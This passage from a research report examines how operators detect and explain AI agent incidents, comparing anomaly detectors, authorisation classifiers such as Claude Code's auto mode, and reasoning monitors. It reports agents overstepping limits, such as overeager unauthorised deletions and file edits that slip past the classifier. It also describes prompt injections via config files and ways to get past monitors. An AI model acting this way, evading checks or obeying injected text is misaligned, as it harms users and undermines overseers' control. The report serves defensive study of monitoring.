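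The share of incidents caused by attackers also depends on how agents are used, because an agent can make a mistake in any task but faces attacks only where outsiders can reach it. Coding agents account for 67 of Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents, more than any other kind of agent. A company whose agent answers strangers' emails may therefore see a different mix of accidents and attacks from the one in the catalogue.

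Experiments can hold exposure constant by repeatedly presenting an agent with the same hazard. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents in simulated environments and ran five models on them. Each model caused harm more often without an attacker (20% to 31% of runs) than with planted instructions (0% to 28%). The shortage of prompt injections among real incidents may therefore be partly genuine, since current models seem better at resisting planted instructions than at noticing ordinary hazards. However, when the attacker had supplied a malicious or altered tool, the models caused harm in 49% to 73% of runs. As with other injection tests, these rates apply only after an agent has met the hazard, so they can't show how often accidents and attacks occur in everyday use.

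## Can a record of normal behaviour reveal both kinds of anomaly?

A record of an agent's normal behaviour can help reveal both accidents and attacks, as long as they make the agent depart visibly from its usual pattern. It is much less useful against harmful acts that look like ordinary work, and it causes false alarms when ordinary work changes.

The technique is called anomaly detection. It appeals mainly because it doesn't need examples of past incidents, which are scarce and skewed towards the kinds that people notice and publish. A company whose agent works every night soon has hundreds of records of ordinary work.

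### Distance from the norm

The operator first collects benign traces, which are records of runs that went well. Software then turns each trace into numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, and scores every new trace by its distance from the benign ones. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alert.

Suppose the shop's agent averages 20 database queries a night, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 4. A night with 32 queries is three standard deviations above the average. Real systems make the same kind of comparison across hundreds of numbers at once.

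Operators usually base the threshold on the benign traces. To limit false alarms to 1%, they choose the score that 99% of benign traces fall below. That limit holds only while the agent's future tasks resemble those in the collection, and this method gives no estimate of how many harmful runs will exceed the threshold. When harm is rare, most alarms can be false even at a 1% false positive rate, for the reason given in the section on telemetry.

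### A changed order and a changed argument

Suppose every month the shop's agent reads a ticket, backs up the orders, deletes that month's test orders and runs the report. In one bad run, it deletes the orders before backing them up. In another, it follows the usual sequence but deletes the contents of "orders_old". The second run differs from a normal run only in an argument, which is a detail the agent gives to a tool, such as a table's name.

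| What the detector compares | Deletion before backup | Deletion from the wrong table | Harmless second look at the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls to each tool | Missed | Missed | False alarm |
| Exact order of tools | Caught | Missed | False alarm |
| Exact order and arguments | Caught | Caught | False alarm |

The strictest detector catches both bad runs, but it would also raise an alert every month because the month's name had changed, for example from "March" to "April". It would have to learn that the month can change but the table must stay the same. Exact matching is also too strict about the order of actions. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that it treats two sequences as different even if one merely contains an extra action.

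Changed arguments are hard to detect. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), Zavrak trained detectors on labelled examples of normal and attacked runs. One detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both a tool's arguments and its response, but only 37% of the 57 attacks that changed the arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another may change the text no more than ordinary variation does.

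Zavrak also compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The same type of detector scored 0.92 when given the content of arguments and responses, but 0.64 when given little more than the tools' names and the length of their responses.

### Skynet

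In *Skynet* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe a detector for systems in which several agents share a task. Skynet turns each run into a graph. Each point is a step, such as a planning decision, a tool call or a message, and arrows between the points show which step came first, which agent delegated work to which, and which steps used the results of others.

Two models then process the graph. The semantic model uses information about each step itself, including the agent's role, the tool and whether the step succeeded. The structural model uses each step's relation to the others, such as how many it connects to and how much of the later work it influences. Zhang and colleagues use both because an attack may redirect information through familiar actions, whereas a fault may corrupt the content without changing the structure.

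To train the models, software makes altered copies of normal runs. Harmless copies reword a note or swap two independent steps. Bad copies break one of four regularities: agents keep to their roles, information comes from the expected sources, agents complete and hand back delegated work, and retries eventually stop. The models learn to place harmless copies close to the original and bad copies further away. Skynet therefore never trains on a real attack or failure. However, the four regularities reflect known kinds of trouble, so Skynet may be less able to detect new kinds than the phrase "benign-only training" suggests.

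Skynet groups the normal runs into 150 clusters, because normal work takes many forms. The score of a new run *G* is its squared distance from the nearest cluster:

*S*(*G*) = min ‖*z*(*G*) − *c*ₖ‖², for *k* = 1 to 150

Here *z*(*G*) is the position the two models assign to the run, and *c*ₖ is the centre of cluster *k*. In a separate comparison, Skynet detected 95% of anomalies with 150 clusters and 66% with one.

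Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can plant instructions, alter what agents pass to each other and spread a harmful plan across several agents so that each step looks innocent. They also assume that the attacker can't forge an agent's identity, change the records or tamper with the detector, Skynet. So Skynet wouldn't help against someone who stole an agent's password and used it from another computer.

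The training data were 4,494 normal runs from ETO, a public collection in which agents do simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. Another 562 ETO runs served to measure false alarms, and Skynet wrongly flagged about five of them (0.89%). The anomalies came from three other collections:

| Kind of anomaly | Collection | Cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without an attacker | AgentErrorBench | 200 | 100% |
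| The agent's own failures | ATBench | 135 | 76% |
| Adversarial manipulation | Agent-SafetyBench | 111 | 100% |
| Hostile instructions from the user | ATBench | 39 | 95% |
| Hostile instructions in material the agent reads | ATBench | 77 | 74% |
| Hostile instructions in a tool's description | ATBench | 52 | 90% |
| Jailbreaks | ATBench | 61 | 85% |
| Malicious tools | ATBench | 25 | 100% |
| Corrupted tool feedback | ATBench | 44 | 89% |
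| Unreliable information | ATBench | 64 | 81% |

The last two kinds could come from either a fault or an attacker. Skynet detected 83% of the ATBench cases and 89% of all 808 anomalies.

These results probably overstate how well Skynet separates normal runs from anomalous ones. All the normal test runs came from the same collection as the training data, and all the anomalies came from elsewhere, so a detector could do well just by recognising an unfamiliar source. Guardian, a rival detector, also caught every case in the two collections where Skynet scored 100%, with an even lower false positive rate. However, it caught only 18% of the ATBench cases.

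A better test would use normal and anomalous runs from the same source. ATBench contains 503 safe runs, but Zhang and colleagues did not use them to measure false alarms. If Skynet also flagged 80% of those, its 83% detection rate would be little evidence that it can tell unsafe runs from safe ones. Zavrak tested detectors on both halves of ATBench, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.78, catching 61% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagging 21% of safe ones. Skynet works differently and might do better, but Zavrak's detectors had the advantage of training on labelled examples from ATBench.

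### TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives explicit rules from normal behaviour. The system needs only a log of the agent's tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, so an operator can use it without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of its test agents directs patients to clinic departments. The agent looks up a list of symptoms, asks for recommended departments and then fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can fetch the two checklists in either order.

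TraceAegis uses past runs to arrange the tools in a hierarchy, with the symptom lookup on the first level, the recommendation on the second and the departments on the third. It treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits the run into two short units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry, so the units are the same whichever department comes first.

A language model then derives behavioural rules from the units. If past patients with knee pain and arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the combined rule lists both symptoms as reasons for going there. TraceAegis first checks whether the units in a new run have occurred before. An agent that contacted a department before looking up the symptoms would fail this check. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the details fit the rule. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat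 department would fail this second check.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles a company's purchase requests. For each agent, they used 150 anomalies with an unfamiliar sequence and 150 with a familiar sequence but wrong details. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 141 of the clinic agent's sequence anomalies and 148 of its detail anomalies. For the purchasing agent, it caught all 150 sequence anomalies and 130 detail anomalies. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it caught only 64 of the purchasing agent's detail anomalies, so its performance depends heavily on the language model.

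The published scores for DeepSeek-V3 imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal clinic runs (3%) and 21 in 300 purchasing runs (7%). The scores aren't separated into faults and attacks. The unfamiliar sequences came from improper requests and malicious tool responses, but many of the wrong details could equally have come from a broken tool or an attacker.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The agent normally collects context, prepares it, analyses the code, checks the code as it runs and writes a report. In one attack, testers hid instructions in a configuration file so that the agent wrote its report before checking the code as it ran. They also replaced a normal web link with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 crafted sequence anomalies. Liu and colleagues report this as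 94.3% accuracy, but the figure doesn't account for false alarms.

All three agents followed largely fixed workflows, which suits a system that treats unfamiliar sequences as suspicious. A coding agent that fixes a different bug every day would produce many legitimate sequences that are new to TraceAegis.

### Google's layered service

Google announced a commercial service called Agent Anomaly Detection at its 2026 Cloud Next conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Customers must apply for access and switch the service on for each agent, and the agent's logs must include the content of prompts and responses.

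Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of detection. The first uses fast statistical and machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second examines those sessions and gives a verdict with a written explanation. The third examines individual tool calls and their arguments. Running the expensive analysis on only part of the traffic saves money, but a harmful session that the first layer does not flag may never reach the second.

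The service analyses logs separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop an action before it takes effect. If it had been monitoring an agent like the one at PocketOS, the database could have been deleted before the alert arrived.

Google's categories mix faults with attacks. "Tool misuse" covers both indirect prompt injection and unsafe use of tools, and "resource exhaustion" includes both intentional and runaway consumption. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a separate service that looks for recognised signs of attack, such as a reverse shell (a connection through which an outsider can control a machine). A match with one of those signs is better evidence of an attacker than an unusual score. Google Cloud's overview of Agent Anomaly Detection gives no accuracy figures.

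### Variation between runs

Agents don't do the same task the same way each time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), Yagubyan ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order in which the models called tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, while the arguments they passed to the tools had an average of 0.69. For deliberately vague requests, argument similarity fell to 0.52.

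Variation in arguments had no significant relationship with success, and most of it was harmless, such as a differently worded search. The order of tools was more closely related to success. Agents got 90% of tasks right where the order was consistent and 61% where it was not. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may vary by different amounts.

A detector that reacts to every new argument will raise many false alarms, but one that ignores arguments will miss the deletion of the wrong table. Skynet's harmless copies and TraceAegis's interchangeable tools can make a detector less sensitive to harmless changes. *GraphACM* can do the same by comparing what an agent does at points that several runs have in common, instead of comparing whole sequences. But none of these methods can determine from past runs alone whether a new table name is harmless, because that depends on the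 current task.

### New tasks and new models

A detector may also mistake a new task for misbehaviour. Zavrak found that detectors partly memorise the tasks in their training data. The detector that mostly used tool names scored 0.90 when training and test runs shared the same tasks, but only 0.64 on new tasks. The score of the detector that used the content dropped from 0.99 to 0.89. A company that tests a detector only on familiar tasks will therefore overestimate how well it will do on new ones.

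Replacing the model can have a similar effect. If the shop's new model lists every table before each query, every run may look abnormal. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Naagarajan and Streif report that a record of normal behaviour is no longer valid after a change of agent, so each deployment needs its own record and periodic checks.

The usual response is to collect a new baseline after each change. The operator then has to review the first runs another way, because the detector doesn't yet have a baseline to compare them with. Updating the baseline continuously avoids this gap, but if an agent gradually starts reading more tables than it needs, each update may add a little more of this behaviour to the baseline.

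### Ordinary commands and bad habits

Some harmful acts are common commands run in the wrong place, such as deleting a storage volume in a live system instead of a test copy. A detector that records only "delete volume" will miss this, so it must also record which environment the command affects. Skynet had the most trouble detecting instructions planted in material the agent read and the agent's own failures. Zhang and colleagues say these most closely resembled normal work, and they recommend also checking the content. Another option is a monitor that checks whether the user authorised the action, however common it is.

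Unintended behaviour in the benign data is harder to deal with. For example, the shop agent's nightly visits to the table of home addresses would look normal, and Skynet could even give them their own cluster. TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has learned, so one unnoticed run in which the agent deleted data before backing it up could lead it to treat the order of the two steps as interchangeable.

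Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector remained useful when about 30% of its supposedly benign runs were unlabelled failures. This is reassuring when the failures are mixed, but less so when the same habit appears in every run. Keeping only runs with correct results doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can produce the right report after reading data it had no reason to open.

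### Tests on errors that nobody planted

Researchers have tested many detectors only on artificial errors. *TrajAD* (2026) altered successful runs to create bad ones, *Trajectory Guard* (2026) used synthetic tests, and *ATBench* (2026) generated safe and unsafe runs in pairs. Such errors are easy to label, but a detector may learn to recognise how they were made.

Some studies have used errors that agents made on their own. Naagarajan and Streif collected 660 runs in which an agent served simulated airline and retail customers. They used the only 64 successful runs as the record of normal behaviour. Their detector compared the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes before choosing each action) with that record and scored each run by its most unusual step.

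The detector reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for counting steps and 0.55 for comparing text. At a false positive rate of 10%, only a quarter of alerts would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed. These figures imply that the detector would catch about 63% of failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first.

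The study offers only limited evidence about destructive actions, because the agent gave up in most of the failures, and only 66 of the 596 contained a step that made the goal unreachable. Operators also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model from someone else usually lack.

In *MAADBench* (2026), Ma, Hofmann and colleagues had teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles with known answers, so software could label each mistake. They tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them wrong. The best method that learned only from normal actions reached an AUROC of 0.70, while the best that also learned from labelled mistakes reached 0.88. Mistakes in planning the order of the puzzles were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Detection also varied with the model behind the agents,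 with one method's AUROC differing by up to 0.38.

An older study, *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), assembled 4,275 and 894 labelled traces from two multi-agent systems. Zavrak reports that it detected up to 98% of failures, but it relied on labelled examples, so it doesn't show what a record of normal behaviour can do alone. Ma and colleagues ran their tests in simulations, as did Naagarajan and Streif, and neither included natural attacks. It is still unknown how well a detector trained only on normal behaviour would find both accidents and attacks in the same company's everyday work.

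### Why a high score does not identify a cause

An anomaly score measures how far a run is from the norm, and different causes can produce the same distance. Suppose the shop's agent deletes "orders_old" in one run because of a hostile ticket and in another because it took an overeager shortcut. If both runs use the same sequence of tools, a detector that scores only that sequence must give them the same score.

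A Skynet alert suggests that something is wrong but barely changes the odds between an attack and the agent's own failure. On ATBench, Skynet flagged 74% of the cases with hostile instructions injected into material the agent read, and 76% of those with the agent's own failures. If such failures were six times as common as these injections in a company's work, and Skynet caught the same shares there, failures would still be about six times as common among the correct alerts.

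The alert may also point to the wrong moment. In tests by Ma and colleagues where one mistake led to others, detectors generally caught the first mistake slightly less often than similar isolated mistakes, but caught mistakes in the middle of the chain more often. In the shop, the alert might therefore point to the deletion, even though the hostile ticket or the agent's first wrong assumption came several steps earlier.

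## Can a monitor tell whether an action was authorised before it runs?

A monitor can compare an action with the user's request before the action runs. In tests, one such monitor caught most plainly dangerous commands, but it did much worse when the request was vague or when authorisation depended on information it didn't have, such as who owned a file.

### Unusual actions and unauthorised ones

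A monitor that judges authorisation can disagree with a baseline detector, which looks for departures from an agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the shop's developer makes a copy of "orders_old" and tells the agent to delete the original. A baseline detector would probably raise an alert because the agent has never done this before, but the developer authorised it. The next month, she tells the agent to leave the test orders alone until the accountants have finished. If the agent deletes them on the usual night anyway, the deletion is unauthorised even though it matches the agent's usual behaviour.

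*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this ability by changing only the authorisation while the operation stays the same. Each scenario comes in four versions, so a model that only recognises dangerous operations can't get them all right. Results varied widely between systems. Out of 24 pairs of related cases, one system judged both cases correctly in 4 pairs, another in 20 and a third in 23.

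### Fixed rules

A fixed rule allows or blocks a kind of action whatever the circumstances. In Claude Code, the software around the model enforces these rules, and Anthropic notes that instructions in a prompt can't change what the rules allow. A rule against deleting tables would have prevented the deletion of "orders_old", whether it resulted from a hostile ticket or an overeager shortcut by the agent. It would also have blocked the deletion that the developer requested, unless she changed the rule first.

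Software can instead choose a new set of permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared models that do this. In 21% of tasks, RoBERTa-large withheld at least one permission the agent needed, so the task would have failed. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but it left more risk because it granted more permissions the agent didn't need.

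People are also tempted to write loose rules when the existing ones are strict. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered any command that starts the programming language Python, which lets an agent do almost anything. OpenAI found the same habit among a sizable minority of its own staff.

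### Human approval

An agent can ask the user to approve each action, since she knows better than any monitor what she meant, but she may not read every request carefully. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most single actions are harmless. Cursor built an automated reviewer for its coding agent, and one reason it gives is that people stop reading requests carefully after they have seen enough of them.

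### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic launched auto mode, its automated reviewer for Claude Code, on 24 March 2026. According to the documentation, quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the reviewer checks whether an action "matches what you asked for". In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

In auto mode, a probe scans the results of tool calls, such as web pages and files, before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning that the text is suspect and that the agent should keep to the user's request. A separate model, the classifier, then judges the actions the agent proposes and can block them.

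In the shop, the probe might flag a hostile bug ticket when the agent opened it, and the classifier might block the deletion that followed. An overeager shortcut involves no hostile input for the probe to flag, so only the classifier could stop it. Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both, but the classifier blocks a dangerous action whatever prompted it. A warning from the probe is therefore some evidence of an attack, but a block by the classifier does little to identify the cause.

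An injection has to get past both checks to do harm. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports Johann Rehberger's claim that his attack did so 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode even stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode sorts them into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow | Run without review |
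| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | Run without review |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and starting other agents | The classifier decides |

Anthropic exempted edits inside the project because reviewing them would slow routine coding, and developers can inspect and undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions of files. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest rules, such as permission to run anything in Python, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

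The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Any action it allows runs. If the filter blocks the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. This saves time and money because most actions need only the fast filter.

After a block, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer method rather than a way round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision returns to the user. At launch, an unattended run ended at that point because there was nobody to ask. Anthropic's current documentation describes a looser rule, under which the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An unattended agent can therefore keep looking for other routes.

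Delegation needs extra checks because one agent's instructions to another take the place of the user's message, so everything in them would seem authorised. The classifier checks the assignment before the second agent starts. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, in case hostile text misled that agent along the way, but a problem found then leads only to a warning.

### What the classifier sees

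The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to allow an action, for example by claiming that the user had approved something earlier. It removed tool results because injected instructions arrive in them. In tests, adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

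The disadvantage is that the classifier lacks facts about the system. If an agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. In the shop, its input would include the command to delete "orders_old" but not the five years of records in the table. Anthropic has since supplied some facts from sources other than the agent. For instance, before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

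The classifier also has to decide what counts as consent. According to the current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because a force-push overwrites a project's shared history and the user hasn't said which branch (a separate line of work on the code) the agent may overwrite. An approval normally covers one action.

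Users can set limits in the same way, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

Because the verdict depends on the user's words, anyone who can write as the user can strongly influence it. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode by inducing the agent to propose particular calls. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call tested. This is reasonable if the real user wrote the message, but it gives little protection against an attacker who has logged in as the developer.

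### The error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before launch. It measured the false positive rate on its employees' ordinary work, and the false negative rates on real overeager actions and artificial attempts to steal data.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
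| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data thefts | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the number of wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but it let through a larger number of dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

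The 17% is also imprecise, because it represents about nine misses among 52 actions. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. This range assumes the 52 actions were typical, but Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The same formula gives a range of about 4% to 7% for the data thefts, but those were artificial, and real ones may be harder or easier to recognise.

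### A stress test with 81% misses

An independent test in April 2026 found a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services in simulated systems where the permitted targets sat beside others with similar names. A request could be as direct as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" or as vague as a remark that the job "could use attention".

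The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unauthorised actions (81%, 95% interval 74% to 87%) and blocked about a fifth of the authorised ones.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
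| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

More than a third of the actions were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored item, it often edited the file that listed the items instead. Anthropic's reason for exempting such edits is weaker here, because an edit to a file that controls a live system can do damage before a developer checks the file's history. According to the current documentation, auto mode still exempts most edits in the working folder, except those to certain protected files.

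Ji and colleagues emphasise that the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks and labels were so different. Anthropic's cases came from everyday work, and each had seemed wrong to someone. Ji and colleagues wrote requests to test the limits of the user's authority, then mechanically labelled an action unauthorised if it touched anything outside the ticket number, owner and environment that the request covered. A classifier that isn't given tool results often can't determine who owns a job, so the test targeted a known weakness of the design.

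Claude Opus applied the rule to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. If 12% of all the labels were wrong, that would be about 30 labels. Even if all 30 were authorised actions that Opus had counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. The more serious limits are that the test used one model, Sonnet 4.6, with one run per request, and that Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

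The classifier's errors suggest that it responded more to the size of an operation than to its target. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide group, although differences between the kinds of task explain part of this gap. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent finished safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

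Anthropic's case for auto mode is based partly on a comparison with people, which it published in August 2026. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

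Anthropic also counted 800 commands that only auto mode stopped and six that only the tester stopped. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers also became less careful as they worked. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

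The study is good evidence that people who face a stream of requests miss obvious dangers. It is weaker evidence about a developer guarding her own company's database, because the testers worked on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the borderline cases in the stress test. Catch rates alone don't show which reviewer is better, since a reviewer that refused everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

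Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

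Some later changes did reduce misses. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the systems it protects. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On examples Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

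### Review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex relies more on a fixed boundary. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. According to OpenAI's documentation, actions inside the sandbox run without review, and a separate model judges requests to go beyond it, such as by opening a blocked network connection or editing an outside folder.

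*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. About 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer method in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

In artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that came from prompt injection. The injection figure covers only running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when other injected actions, such as deletion, are included, mainly because the reviewer rated some of the actions as not serious enough to stop. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real cases.

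The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. The other 0.9% may include correct refusals as well as false positives, because users may have approved some of those requests without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands and that such a system can't guarantee security. A sandbox limits the damage from such mistakes, but it doesn't prevent an agent from deleting a file that the user needs if the file is inside the sandbox.

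### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, proposed checking this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Anthropic sees this monitoring as a complement to auto mode, because the reasoning may reveal a bad purpose behind an action that looks harmless.

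This source of evidence is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for UK AISI, reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps and are better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI gave no figures on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. It also found that recent models were better at getting past a monitor given only their actions, so ignoring the reasoning, as auto mode does, doesn't avoid the problem.

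Visible reasoning is also of limited use for detecting overeager actions, because the agent has no hostile purpose to reveal. The shop's agent might truthfully write that the old table is causing the error and that deleting it will let the report run. A monitor could identify the reason for the deletion from this, but it would still have to determine whether the developer had allowed it.

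## How do investigators establish what caused an anomaly?

Investigators compare records from the agent with records from the systems it used, rule out explanations that don't fit, and rerun the task without the suspected cause. Reruns can give strong evidence that a planted instruction affected the agent's behaviour. But they usually take longer than the incident, and they may be impossible if nobody kept the necessary records.

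### What classification schemes sort by

Several research groups have published schemes for classifying agents' failures, but most of the labels describe a failure without explaining its cause. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts anomalies by where they appear. ("AgentOps" is the survey's term for running and maintaining agents.) Anomalies within an agent concern its reasoning, planning, actions, memory or computing environment. Those between agents include unclear task specifications, security problems, misplaced trust and failures to stop at the right time. The survey defines an anomaly as something that interrupts a task or prevents its effective completion, so an overeager deletion that leaves the shop's report working might not count as one.

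A follow-up survey by an overlapping team, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, reclassifies security anomalies as anomalies that occur within an agent. It defines them as operations that break security policies, access rules or identity constraints. It adds that an attacker may have induced them, so they need not come from the agent's own intention or a malfunction. Investigators therefore cannot determine the cause from the label alone.

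*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of an incident into three categories. System factors include the model's training and the software around it. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. One prompt injection can involve all three categories. For example, an outsider puts hostile text on a web page (contextual), the software fails to filter it (system), and the model treats it as a command (cognitive).

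The table applies these schemes, and the older split shown by In-Q-Tel, to an agent that emails a customer file to an outsider.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Planted text caused the email | The agent misread the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Where the failure appears | Security | Reasoning or task specification |
| Wang, Pei and colleagues | Where the failure appears | Security | Security, reasoning or task specification |
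| Ezell and colleagues | What contributed | System, contextual and cognitive | Cognitive, often with contextual or system factors |
| In-Q-Tel | Whether someone intended the failure | Intentional | Unintentional |

In-Q-Tel's split separates the two cases most clearly, but an investigator can't use it without already knowing the cause.

Wang, Li and colleagues also list root causes separately, grouped by the team that would fix them: infrastructure, the model, or the instructions and code that connect the two. For security anomalies, the list includes compromised tools, a model that is susceptible to injection, and weak rules for communication between agents. The grouping helps a company assign repairs, but all three of these causes can apply to the same attack.

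### The evidence an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of factor with the records that could reveal it. The user's prompts and the outside material that the agent read help to identify contextual factors, for example, while the model's written reasoning and its actions can bear on all three kinds. An investigator who wants to separate accidents from attacks needs at least these records:

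| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The original request and the user's later messages | Did the user ask for this? |
| Everything the agent read, with its origin and time | Did an outsider's text reach the agent before it acted? |
| All tool calls, including refused ones | What did the agent try first, and did it work round a block? |
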